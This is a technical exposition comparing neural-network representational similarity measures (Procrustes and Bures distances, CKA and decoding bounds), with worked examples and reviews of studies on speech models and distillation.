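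The two plus signs provide a check. Let $a=(1,-1,0,0)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $b=(0,0,1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, the patterns that separate input 1 from input 2 and input 3 from input 4. The kernels are

$$K_X=2aa^\top+2bb^\top,\qquad K_Y=8aa^\top+2bb^\top.$$

The matrix under the square root in the fidelity is $16aa^\top+4bb^\top$. Its square root is $4aa^\top+2bb^\top$, which has trace 6, the same as the nuclear norm of $X^\top Y$. The squared Bures distance is therefore $4+10-12=2$, and NBS is $6/\sqrt{40}\approx0.949$. Both match the earlier results.

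Comparing the square roots of these two kernels entry by entry would also have given the Procrustes distance, because the kernels share their eigenvectors, but the two distances generally differ. Take two one-neuron networks with responses $u_1$ and $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$, which are 45 degrees apart. The Frobenius distance between the square roots of their kernels is 1, but the Procrustes distance is $\sqrt{2-\sqrt2}\approx0.765$. The Bures formula gives 0.765 because the product inside the fidelity accounts for the optimal rotation.

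Harvey and colleagues prove the lemma differently, by showing that $X^\top YY^\top X$, $K_XK_Y$ and $K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The fidelity is therefore the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $K_XK_Y$, which are 16 and 4 in the example. Using the kernels takes much less computation than using the cross-covariance when neurons far outnumber inputs. With 200 inputs and 50,000 neurons, each kernel has 40,000 entries and the cross-covariance has 2.5 billion.

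### Unequal widths, pairwise distances and large samples

The matrix $K_X^{1/2}$ is $M\times M$ for a layer of any width, and its Procrustes distance from $X$ is zero because the two have the same kernel. The map from $X$ to $K_X^{1/2}$ is therefore a feature map of the kind Williams and colleagues require, with $M$ columns for every network. Their Proposition 1 then gives the triangle inequality for $d$ between networks of any widths, and Proposition 2 gives it for $\theta$ once each root has norm one. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, use the same kind of argument to prove directly that the Bures distance is a metric. They write it as the smallest Frobenius distance between a factor $A$ with $AA^\top=K_X$ and a factor $B$ with $BB^\top=K_Y$.

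The Bures distance is zero only if the two kernels are identical, which happens exactly when every pair of inputs is the same distance apart in both networks. The kernel gives the squared distances through $D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, from the first section, and centering the rows and columns of $D$ recovers the kernel, $K=-\frac12CDC$. (The 2023 paper prints the last term of $D_{ij}$ as $K_{ij}^2$. For inputs 1 and 2 in $Y$, which are 4 apart, that would give a squared distance of $4+4-16=-8$ instead of 16.) The angular distance $\theta$ is zero when the pairwise distances of one network are a constant multiple of the other's. Two networks with identical RSA distance matrices therefore have a Procrustes distance of zero, even though RSA never aligns them.

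The two forms of the distance also make its large-sample behavior easier to see. If the neurons are fixed and the number of inputs $M$ grows, the cross-covariance keeps the same dimensions and, divided by $M$, converges to a fixed matrix by the law of large numbers. If the inputs are fixed and the number of neurons $N$ sampled from a large population grows, the kernels keep the same dimensions and converge after division by $N$. Harvey and colleagues conclude that $d/\sqrt{MN}$ converges in each case, and by the theorem this also holds for the form whose matrices grow without limit. The second case matters to neuroscientists, who may record a few hundred cells from a region with millions. Letting $M$ and $N$ grow together requires functional analysis, and the argument gives no rate of convergence.

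### Moving Gaussians and purifying quantum states

The Bures distance is also the 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions with mean zero and covariances $K_X$ and $K_Y$. These Gaussians describe random linear readouts of the two representations. If $w$ contains an independent standard normal weight for each neuron in $X$, then $Xw$ has one value per input and is a Gaussian vector with covariance $XX^\top=K_X$. Similarly, $Yv$ has covariance $K_Y$ when $v$ contains independent standard normal weights for the neurons in $Y$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible root-mean-square Euclidean distance between $Xw$ and $Yv$ over all joint distributions of $w$ and $v$ in which each remains standard normal.

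One option is a rotation, $v=Qw$. The mean squared difference is then $\|X-YQ\|_F^2$, and the best rotation gives the squared Procrustes distance. No other choice does better. For any dependence with cross-covariance $R=\mathbb E[vw^\top]$, the mean squared difference is

$$\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{Tr}[X^\top YR].$$

No correlation exceeds 1, so $R$ has no singular value above 1 and the trace is at most $\|X^\top Y\|_*$. For the plus signs, a random readout of $X$ has the form $(g,-g,h,-h)$, with $g$ and $h$ independent standard normal variables. The optimal transport plan maps it to $(2g,-2g,h,-h)$, which has the distribution of a random readout of $Y$. The mean squared change is $\mathbb E[g^2+g^2]=2$, which equals the squared Procrustes distance.

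These Gaussians live in a space with one axis per input. It would be a mistake to use the covariances between neurons, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$, which do not record which input produced which response. Suppose $Y'$ is the plus sign $X$ with the responses to inputs 2 and 3 exchanged. The covariance between neurons is twice the identity matrix for both, so their Bures distance is zero, but the Procrustes distance between $X$ and $Y'$ is 2. (Covariances between neurons do have a use when a network's responses to a single input are noisy, as a later section explains.)

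The soft matching distance also compares distributions in the space of inputs. It matches individual tuning curves, whereas the Procrustes distance depends only on the tuning curves' second moments.

Exactly the same mathematics appears in quantum physics, where a density matrix, which is positive semidefinite with trace 1, describes a system in an uncertain state. Such a system can always be treated as part of a larger system whose state is certain, and the vector that describes the larger system is called a purification. Many purifications yield the same density matrix, and they differ only by a unitary transformation, the complex counterpart of a rotation, of the extra part. Uhlmann's theorem, as stated in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), equates the fidelity of two density matrices with the largest overlap between a purification of one and a purification of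 the other.

| Quantum theory | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Density matrix | Kernel divided by its trace |
| Purification | $X/\lVert X\rVert_F$, written as one long vector |
| Extra part of the larger system | Neurons |
| Unitary transformation of the extra part | Rotation or reflection of the neurons |
| Fidelity as the largest overlap | Procrustes similarity |

*Principles of Quantum Communication Theory* (2020) states the theorem with one purification fixed and only the unitary varying, which is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The book defines fidelity as the square of the quantity used here, so its formula gives 0.9 instead of 0.949 for the plus signs. Kernels do not usually have trace 1, but *Security of Quantum Key Distribution* gives the scaling rule $\mathcal F(\alpha K,\beta K')=\sqrt{\alpha\beta}\,\mathcal F(K,K')$, which explains the denominator of NBS.

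The ideas behind the theorem predate its use on neural networks. *Dynamical Aspects of Information Storage in Quantum-Mechanical Systems* credits Jozsa with introducing the fidelity and Uhlmann with the original idea. Dowson and Landau, and Olkin and Pukelsheim, found the formula for the distance between Gaussians. In statistics, *Non-Euclidean statistics for covariance matrices, with applications to diffusion tensor imaging* (2009) treats comparing covariance matrices as the "dual problem" of comparing reflection size-and-shapes. Pigoli and colleagues later extended that distance to infinite-dimensional covariances to compare the sounds of Romance languages. In *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes* (2018), Masarotto, Panaretos and Zemel showed that the extended distance is the Wasserstein distance between Gaussian processes. Harvey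 and colleagues, who brought the result to people who compare networks, cite that paper for similar results and describe their own proof as straightforward. They know of no other similarity measure with the same dual interpretation and leave open whether one exists. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses their result to interpret its shape distances.

### Agreement between linear decoders

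Distances between point clouds are a statement about geometry, while researchers often want to know what a later layer or brain region could read out of a representation. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connected the two questions. Their decoder receives a target $z$, which assigns one number to each input, and chooses weights $w$ that maximize

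$$\frac1M z^\top Xw-\frac12w^\top Gw,\qquad G=\frac aM X^\top X+bI.$$

The first term rewards agreement between the readout $Xw$ and the target. The second penalizes strong readouts (through $a$) and large weights (through $b$). Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^*=\frac1MG^{-1}X^\top z$, so the decoded signal is

$$Xw^*=L_Xz,\qquad L_X=\frac1MXG^{-1}X^\top.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$, this is ridge regression. A second network produces the signal $L_Yz$, and the two networks' decoding similarity for this target is the inner product of their signals, $z^\top L_XL_Yz$.

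The inner product of the two decoded signals depends on the target. Among targets of length one, its largest and smallest values are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(L_XL_Y+L_YL_X)$, and the smallest can be negative. For the two one-neuron networks 45 degrees apart, scaled so that $L_X$ and $L_Y$ have trace 1, these values are 0.60 and −0.10. Even these fairly similar networks therefore have some target for which their decoded signals point in opposing directions.

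To compare networks without choosing a target, one can average over many. If the targets satisfy $\mathbb E[zz^\top]=I$, then

$$\mathbb E\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=\mathrm{Tr}[L_XL_Y],\qquad \mathbb E\|Xw^*-Yv^*\|^2=\|L_X-L_Y\|_F^2,$$

where $v^*$ holds the second decoder's weights. Familiar measures appear for particular penalties. With $a=0$, the matrix $L_X$ is the kernel times a constant. The average similarity, divided by the typical lengths of the two decoded signals, is then linear CKA. With $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$, the root-mean-square difference is the GULP distance. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the normalized similarity is the mean of the *squared* canonical correlations, provided both covariances are invertible.

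Two assumptions limit what this implies about CKA. The first is the choice of decoder. With $a=0$ the weights are proportional to $X^\top z$, so they do not correct for correlations between neurons or for differences in their strength. This decoder amplifies each response pattern by the square of its singular value, whereas least squares would recover all of them equally well. The two plus signs contain the same two patterns, so their least-squares decoders produce identical signals for every target. Their CKA is only 0.857, because the CKA decoder for $Y$ amplifies pattern $a$ four times as much as pattern $b$. A high or low CKA therefore does not show whether ordinary regressions on two layers would perform equally well.

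The second assumption is that $\mathbb E[zz^\top]=I$, so the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated. Under this assumption, two nearly identical photographs of a dog would have unrelated target values, although most real tasks would give them similar ones. If the targets have covariance $K_z$, the average similarity becomes $\mathrm{Tr}[L_XK_zL_Y]$. If every target distinguishes only input 3 from input 4, the normalized similarity of the plus signs rises from 0.857 to 1. The 2024 paper sketches a version in which the targets vary smoothly with the input, but an analyst would have to choose how smoothly.

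### Bounds on the Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance is not itself an average over decoding tasks in this framework, but the average decoding distance constrains it from both sides. The bounds apply to the normalized representation $XG^{-1/2}/\sqrt M$, whose kernel is $L_X$. They are simplest when $G$ is the identity times the layer's total variance. The normalized representation is then the pre-shape $\hat X=X/\|X\|_F$, and $L_X$ is the kernel divided by its trace. Let $D$ be the root-mean-square difference between the decoded signals, so that $D=\|L_X-L_Y\|_F$. Then

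$$2-\sqrt{4-\mathcal R D^2}\ \le\ d(\hat X,\hat Y)^2\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathcal R}\,D.$$

For other choices of $G$, the sum of the traces of $L_X$ and $L_Y$ replaces both the 2 and the square root of the 4. The participation ratio $\mathcal R$ counts, roughly, the directions in which the two matrices differ. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $L_X-L_Y$, it is

$$\mathcal R=\frac{\left(\sum_i|\lambda_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

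$\mathcal R$ equals $n$ if $n$ eigenvalues of $L_X-L_Y$ have the same magnitude and the rest are zero. When $L_X$ and $L_Y$ both have trace 1, these eigenvalues sum to zero, so $\mathcal R$ is at least 2. The product $\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,D$ is the nuclear norm of $L_X-L_Y$.

Both proofs use the Bures form of the distance. For the upper bound, the distance between the unrotated square roots of $L_X$ and $L_Y$ is at least the Bures distance, and an inequality of Powers and Størmer bounds its square by the nuclear norm of $L_X-L_Y$. For the lower bound, one flattens the aligned representations into vectors $x$ and $y$, as in a purification. The nuclear norm of $xx^\top-yy^\top$ is $2\sqrt{1-\mathcal F^2}$, where $\mathcal F$ is the fidelity of $L_X$ and $L_Y$. Summing over neurons turns $xx^\top-yy^\top$ into $L_X-L_Y$ and cannot increase the nuclear norm. Substituting $\mathcal F=1-\frac12d^2$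 gives the bound.

Harvey and colleagues show that the lower bound is exact when both kernels have rank one, and that the upper bound is exact when the kernels share eigenvectors and all their eigenvalues are 0 or 1. If the kernels also have trace 1, the second condition allows each network only one response pattern, and the two networks' patterns must be either the same or orthogonal. Three pairs of networks, in which every network has 100 or 101 uncorrelated response patterns, show that both bounds are exact much more widely.

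- Half shared: one common pattern carries half of each network's variance. The other half is spread evenly over 100 patterns that the other network lacks.
- All turned: each network has 100 equally strong patterns, and each pattern in one is 30 degrees from its counterpart in the other and at right angles to the rest.
- Nothing shared: each network has 100 equally strong patterns, and all of them are uncorrelated with those of the other.

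| Pair | $\mathcal R$ | $D$ | Lower bound on $d$ | Actual $d$ | Upper bound on $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plus signs | 2 | 0.424 | 0.304 | 0.320 | 0.775 |
| Half shared | 200 | 0.071 | 0.518 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All turned | 200 | 0.071 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 1.000 |
| Nothing shared | 200 | 0.141 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The second and third pairs have the same $D$ and $\mathcal R$, but one lies on the upper bound and the other on the lower bound. The same constructions work for any number of patterns and for other angles and shares of variance, so no bound that uses only $D$ and $\mathcal R$ can be sharper at these participation ratios.

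Rearranging the lower bound and using $\mathcal R\ge2$ gives $D\le\sqrt2\,d(\hat X,\hat Y)$, so networks at a small Procrustes distance always have similar decoded signals on average. The converse fails when the networks differ in many directions, and Harvey and colleagues conclude that the Procrustes distance is the stricter notion of dissimilarity.

That conclusion needs care, because $D$ is an absolute distance between signals whose length varies. In the last pair, the networks have no pattern in common, and the Procrustes distance is as large as it can be. $D$ is 0.141, only a tenth of its largest possible value of $\sqrt2$, but the decoded signals have a typical length of just 0.1, since each pattern carries 1 per cent of the variance. Two unrelated signals of that length would differ by the same amount. CKA, which divides by the lengths, is 0 for this pair. The 2024 paper notes that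 what counts as a small $D$ depends on $\mathcal R$, and reports of an average decoding distance should include the length of the decoded signals. The framework also covers only linear regression on a fixed set of inputs, and its extension to classifiers remains open.

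## Why Procrustes distance and CKA can rank networks differently

Procrustes similarity and linear CKA both compare two layers through the cross-covariance $X^\top Y$, and neither changes under rotation, reflection or overall scaling. They can still differ on which of two networks is closer to a third, because they add up the singular values of $X^\top Y$ differently.

### The same singular values, added differently

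Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of $X^\top Y$, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a layer's responses along one principal direction, multiplied by the number of inputs, which cancels below. Then

$$\cos\theta(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i}\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i}},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i^2}}.$$

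Procrustes similarity adds the singular values and divides by total variances. CKA adds their squares and divides by totals of squared variances.

Comparing a layer with itself shows how much weight each measure gives each direction. Suppose the layer has variance 10 along one direction and variance 1 along each of ten others. Both scores equal 1, but the strong direction contributes 10 of the 20 in the Procrustes sum (50 per cent) and 100 of the 110 in the CKA sum (91 per cent). Mean CCA, which ignores variance, would give that direction a weight of 9 per cent.

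For two different layers, let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be their unit-length response patterns. The CKA numerator is then

$$\sum_i\sigma_i^2=\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i^\top v_j)^2.$$

CKA weights the overlap between two patterns by the product of their variances, so a match between two patterns of variance 10 counts a hundred times as much as a match between two patterns of variance 1. In the Procrustes sum, it counts ten times as much. A layer's few highest-variance patterns therefore largely determine its CKA with any other layer, unless its variances are nearly equal.

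### Three networks in two different orders

Take eleven centered, orthonormal response patterns and three networks with eleven neurons each, one neuron per pattern.

| Network | Variance of pattern 1 | Variance of each of patterns 2–11 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 |

B keeps A's strongest pattern intact and loses the other ten. C keeps all eleven, but its response to the strongest is only 63 per cent as large as A's. Because the patterns are shared, $\sigma_i=\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_i}$, and the scores are

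$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{100}{\sqrt{110}\sqrt{100}}=0.953,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A,C)=\frac{40+10}{\sqrt{110}\sqrt{26}}=0.935,$$

$$\cos\theta(A,B)=\frac{10}{\sqrt{20\cdot10}}=0.707,\qquad \cos\theta(A,C)=\frac{\sqrt{40}+10}{\sqrt{20\cdot14}}=0.976.$$

CKA ranks B as closer to A, while Procrustes similarity ranks C as closer. When two networks share the same patterns, CKA is the cosine of the angle between their lists of variances, and Procrustes similarity is the cosine of the angle between their lists of amplitudes (the square roots of the variances). A's list of variances, $(10,1,\dots,1)$, points mostly along pattern 1 and is 17.5 degrees from B's. A's list of amplitudes, $(3.16,1,\dots,1)$, is 45 degrees from B's.

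The two measures rank B and C differently whenever C's first variance, $c$, is between 0 and 4.5, not just at 4. Procrustes similarity puts C closer to A than B is for every $c$ above zero, while CKA does so only if $c$ is above 4.5. At $c=0$, C has only the ten weak patterns. Procrustes similarity then gives B and C the same score, 0.707, because the strong pattern carries half of A's variance and the ten weak ones together carry the other half, while CKA gives C only 0.302.

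The triangle inequality does not decide between the two scores, because the arccosine of CKA is a metric as well. Nor does it help to drop the normalization. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) studies the plain Euclidean distance between two centered kernels, each divided by its number of neurons. That is a metric too, and its square has an unbiased estimator. On the three networks, where the division by eleven neurons changes nothing but the units, it gives the same order as CKA:

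| Measure | A to B | A to C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$ | 17.5° | 20.8° | B |
| Euclidean distance between kernels | 3.16 | 6.00 | B |
| Angular Procrustes distance $\theta$ | 45° | 12.7° | C |
| Procrustes distance $d$ | 3.16 | 1.16 | C |

All four rows are true distances, so an analyst could cluster or embed networks with any of them and get different maps.

### How far apart the scores can be

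The two formulas combine into an exact relation. It uses the participation ratio from the previous section, the squared sum of a list of numbers divided by the sum of their squares. Write $R_X$ and $R_Y$ for the participation ratios of the two layers' variances and $R_{XY}$ for that of the singular values $\sigma_i$. Then

$$\cos^2\theta=\mathrm{CKA}\cdot\frac{R_{XY}}{\sqrt{R_XR_Y}}.$$

For A and B, $R_A=3.64$ and the other two ratios are 1, so $\cos^2\theta=0.953/\sqrt{3.64}=0.5$. For A and C, $R_C=7.54$ and $R_{AC}=5.33$, so the factor is $5.33/\sqrt{3.64\times 7.54}=1.02$ and $\cos^2\theta=0.952$. Procrustes similarity is lower than expected from CKA when two networks have many active directions but share few of them.

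A participation ratio lies between 1 and the number of non-zero entries, which here is the rank. Substituting those extremes gives the bounds of Harvey and colleagues, who derived them from standard inequalities between matrix norms. With $r_X$ and $r_Y$ for the ranks of the two kernels,

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}}\ \le\ \cos^2\theta\ \le\ \min(r_X,r_Y)\,\mathrm{CKA}.$$

| Pair | Ranks | Lower bound on $\cos\theta$ | Actual $\cos\theta$ | Upper bound on $\cos\theta$ |
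|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11, 1 | 0.536 | 0.707 | 0.976 |
| A and C | 11, 11 | 0.292 | 0.976 | 1 |

The formula's upper bound for A and C exceeds 1, so the table caps it at 1. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the CKA values alone do not determine the order. The bounds loosen as the rank grows. For two layers of rank 500 with a CKA of 0.9, they only restrict the Procrustes similarity to between 0.04 and 1.

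Harvey and colleagues note that both bounds are exact when the kernels have rank one. The lower bound is also exact at higher ranks if each network's patterns are equally strong and the networks share exactly one pattern. For example, if each network has ten patterns, both scores are 0.1.

Rank-one kernels also show that the two scores are on different scales. If two one-neuron networks have correlation $\rho$, their Procrustes similarity is $|\rho|$ and their CKA is $\rho^2$. Harvey and colleagues report that the two scores can differ two- or three-fold, but a correlation of one third already gives a three-fold difference, even though both scores rank pairs of one-neuron networks in the same order. Only a change in ranking shows that the scores measure different things.

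#### Taking square roots first

A second pair of bounds from Harvey and colleagues does not depend on rank. It replaces each kernel by its positive semidefinite square root before computing CKA:

$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big[K_X^{1/2}K_Y^{1/2}\big]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}K_X\,\mathrm{Tr}K_Y}},\qquad c\ \le\ \cos\theta\ \le\ \sqrt{c(2-c)}.$$

The left inequality holds because $c$ is the overlap of the two square roots before any rotation, which cannot exceed their overlap after the best rotation. The right inequality comes from quantum information theory. If $c=0.9$, the Procrustes similarity lies between 0.9 and 0.995, however many neurons the layers have.

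The kernels of A, B and C share their eigenvectors, so $c$ equals the Procrustes similarity exactly. For two one-neuron networks 45 degrees apart, $c$ is 0.5, the Procrustes similarity is 0.707 and the upper bound is 0.866. Taking the root turns variances into amplitudes, and that alone brings a CKA-style score within a narrow range of the Procrustes similarity, without an alignment step. Most of the possible disagreement between CKA and Procrustes similarity therefore comes from CKA's squared weighting of variances, and much less comes from the rotation of neurons in Procrustes.

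Harvey and colleagues also explain the difference geometrically. CKA corresponds to the Euclidean distance between kernels, and Procrustes similarity corresponds to the Bures distance. Euclidean straight lines can leave the set of possible kernels. For example, extending the line from A's kernel to B's by a tenth of its length gives the ten weak patterns a variance of −0.1, which no responses can have. Bures geodesics avoid this problem. Harvey and colleagues do not conclude that the Bures geometry is better, and they point out that the two distances agree on which sequences of kernels converge.

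#### When CKA is close to 1

Since the same sequences converge under both distances, the Procrustes distance must be small when CKA is close enough to 1. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) includes a lemma to this effect for a Procrustes error that also allows a change of scale. Inequalities used in the previous section give explicit constants.

Let $\mathrm{CKA}=1-\delta$, and divide each kernel by its Frobenius norm. The squared Frobenius distance between the results is $2\delta$. Their difference has rank at most $r=r_X+r_Y$, so its nuclear norm is at most $\sqrt{2r\delta}$. By the Powers–Størmer inequality, the squared Bures distance between the two kernels is no larger than that. The Bures distance is the Procrustes distance between the correspondingly rescaled layers, each of which has norm at least 1, so its square is at least $2(1-\cos\theta)$. Hence

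$$1-\cos\theta\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{r\,\delta}{2}}.$$

Fitting a scale as well leaves a relative squared error of $1-\cos^2\theta$, which is at most twice as large.

For two layers of rank 10, a CKA of 0.999 guarantees a Procrustes similarity of at least 0.9. For two layers of rank 500, that guarantee requires a CKA of 0.99998. Procrustes similarity can in fact drop as rank grows while CKA stays high. If A has a strong pattern of variance 100 and a thousand weak patterns of variance 1, and B again keeps only the strong one, their CKA is still 0.953, but the Procrustes similarity falls from 0.707 to 0.302. If the strong variance $T$ is very large and there are $n$ weak patterns, $\delta$ is about $n/(2T^2)$ and $1-\cos\theta$ is about $n/(2T)$, which equals $\sqrt{n\delta/2}$. Since $r=n+2$ here, the bound is nearly exact.

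*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves a bound with the same square root for uncentered data. If two sets of vectors have pairwise dot products that agree to within $\varepsilon$, the error after the best rotation is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers have known for some years that the choice of score can change a conclusion. In 2021 Ding, Denain and Steinhardt altered representations in ways that independent evidence showed to change what a network computes. Some measures detected the changes and others did not, according to Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. Davari and colleagues later showed that CKA can be moved to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

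Cloos and colleagues optimized similarity scores directly and found, according to Raju's *Geometric Stability* (2026), that high-variance directions can dominate CKA even when the task depends on lower-variance directions. In Raju's own experiments on pretrained encoders, deleting only the leading principal component of a representation reduced its CKA with the original to 0.27.

By the formulas above, CKA after the leading component is deleted is the square root of the remaining share of *squared* variance, and Procrustes similarity is the square root of the remaining share of variance. In a layer where CKA falls to 0.27, the leading component therefore holds 93 per cent of the squared variance, and a copy with only that component would have a CKA of 0.96 with the full layer. The Procrustes similarity after the deletion must be at least 0.47, and would be 0.86 if the remaining variance were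 spread evenly over 100 directions. Such a layer is almost equivalent to its first component under CKA, but may be closer to the remaining components under the Procrustes distance.

#### Ranking speech models

Khaous and Wisniewski compared RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes analysis on a problem whose right answer was known independently of any network. Vowels have a well-documented arrangement in a plane whose axes are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They measured how closely 27 representations of speech reproduced that arrangement in fifteen languages. Six of the representations came from self-supervised models, two from encoders trained on transcriptions, four from neural audio codecs, nine from untrained networks and two from an image model run at two frame rates. Three others were spectral representations that involve no learning, and one was a set of raw measurements of the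 vocal tract's resonances.

The three measures ranked the full set of 27 similarly, but they agreed less on the 16 left after excluding the untrained networks and the image model. This is what one would expect if any reasonable score distinguishes a trained speech model from a random one, while closer comparisons depend on how a measure weights directions. Pretrained models also scored better than the spectral representations on all three measures, by margins of the same order of magnitude relative to each measure's scale.

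The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure. Under RSA, the gap between pretrained models and spectral representations was 0.0545. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average.

Two features of the study limit how far its results on CKA and the Procrustes distance generalize. Each language had between 5 and 28 vowel categories, with one row per category, so no centered matrix had a rank above 27. The two scores can differ far more on thousands of images. Khaous and Wisniewski also projected representations of different widths to a common dimension before the Procrustes alignment, and they note that the definition does not specify which dimension to use. The nuclear-norm formula makes that projection unnecessary.

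#### Training a student network

In distillation, the weighting affects what the student network learns from its teacher. A loss based on CKA gives little reward for strengthening a weakly shared pattern, because the derivative of $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ with respect to $\sigma_i$ is $2\sigma_i$. The derivative of $\sum_i\sigma_i$, the sum used in Procrustes distance, is 1 for every pattern.

In *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, Bhattarai and colleagues tested both losses on language models. The teacher was BERT-large, which has 24 layers, fine-tuned on each task. The student was BERT-base with half its layers removed. They aligned layer 12 of the teacher with layer 6 of the student and evaluated three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence implies another (RTE) and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC).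 Training used the correct labels in the first three rows of the table but not in the last two.

| Training signal | CoLA | RTE | MRPC (accuracy / F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 51.52 | 63.89 | 81.3 / 86.6 |
| The same, plus CKA | 52.04 | 64.62 | 81.3 / 84.6 |
| The same, plus Procrustes | 54.97 | 65.70 | 83.5 / 88.7 |
| Teacher's outputs and CKA, no labels | 52.03 | 64.62 | 81.1 / 87.3 |
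| Teacher's outputs and Procrustes, no labels | 51.03 | 63.37 | 79.1 / 85.9 |

The Procrustes loss did better than CKA on all three tasks in the runs with labels, which the paper emphasizes, but CKA did better on all three in the runs without labels. On RTE, the gap in the runs with labels was three of the 277 validation examples. The paper's significance tests compare each student with a fine-tuned baseline, not Procrustes with CKA.

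When Bhattarai and colleagues aligned all the student's layers, the Procrustes loss scored 56.0, 68.2 and 88.9, compared with 50.2, 63.0 and 87.8 for a CKA method from an earlier study. Different research groups ran the two methods, so the difference may not be due to the loss alone.

In a second experiment, Bhattarai and colleagues distilled OPT-13B, a 40-layer language model, into the 24-layer OPT-1.3B by aligning only their last layers. They scored the students' answers to instructions by their overlap with reference answers. On three test sets, the student trained with CKA scored 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30, and the student trained with Procrustes distance scored 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33. The reported error bars come from different random seeds for generating text, so they do not show how much the scores would change if the students were retrained.

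It is also unclear whether the weighting of directions explains any of these differences. Bhattarai and colleagues compared the Procrustes distance $d$, which depends on overall scale, with $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, which does not. They also tried the Frobenius distance between the two kernels as a loss. It squares the variances as CKA does but keeps the scale, and it scored 11.07, 17.60 and 8.31 on the OPT tests, about the same as Procrustes. Comparing $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ with $1-\cos\theta$ would isolate the weighting.

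Their synthetic test has the same problem. They created 22,026 nearly orthogonal teacher vectors in 1,000 dimensions, adjusted 500-dimensional student vectors to minimize each loss, and counted how many student vectors remained nearly orthogonal. Procrustes and the kernel distance preserved the most. Under the CKA loss, the count fell sharply even as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ approached zero. But the count used a fixed threshold for the inner product, and because the CKA loss ignores scale, the vectors can grow until their inner products exceed that threshold. The paper's theoretical counterexample to CKA adds a constant to every entry of a shrunken kernel. Centering removes that constant, and the two layers then have the same shape under either score.

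### Which directions deserve the weight

CKA's emphasis on strong directions is useful when the weak ones are noise. Suppose a reference network responds to 1,000 inputs with five equally strong patterns. Network D has the same five patterns plus many neurons that respond to each input with independent noise.

| Total noise variance in D, relative to signal | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
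| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.309 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.122 |
| Unlimited | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The noise spreads over almost 1,000 directions, so each has little variance, and squaring makes it negligible until the noise is very strong. Suppose network E has no noise but only three of the five patterns. Both scores between E and the reference are $\sqrt{3/5}=0.775$. When D has as much noise as signal, Procrustes similarity ranks E closer to the reference and CKA ranks D closer, although D contains all the signal and E has lost two fifths of it. An analyst who wants to know whether the networks share a strong, low-dimensional signal would prefer CKA's ranking here.

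CKA's protection has limits. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the last row of the table in general: as the noise grows, CKA between otherwise identical representations falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$, where $k$ is the number of signal dimensions and $P$ the number of inputs. Procrustes similarity has the same ceiling. The noise kernel approaches a multiple of the identity, and the fidelity of the identity with $K_X$ is the sum of $X$'s amplitudes, which is at most $\sqrt{k\,\mathrm{Tr}K_X}$. Very strong noise therefore defeats both scores, and moderate, diffuse noise affects mainly the Procrustes distance. (Estimating the scores from too few inputs is a separate source of disagreement, which a later section covers.)

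CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions misleads when variance is a poor guide to a direction's importance to the network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the variance of its responses but not the network's output. If A's first neuron is a ReLU, such a rescaling turns A into C, so the two networks may compute exactly the same function. B is missing ten response patterns that the next layer may need, yet CKA ranks B closer to A than C is. Shrinking the first neuron's responses further in the same way lowers the CKA between A and its rescaled copy towards 0.30 and the Procrustes similarity towards 0.71. Both scores count the rescaling as a difference, and CKA falls further because the rescaling affects the direction with the largest variance.

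Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of score matters little for networks that solve hard tasks. They prove that if two networks are related by linear maps at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every neuron, the neurons of the first layer match one to one. For rectified linear units, each pair of matched neurons can differ by its own scale factor, so A and C in this example would match perfectly. The theorem therefore supports the view that regression scores and neuron-matching scores will agree on such networks. It does not imply that CKA and the Procrustes distance will, since both depend on these scale factors.

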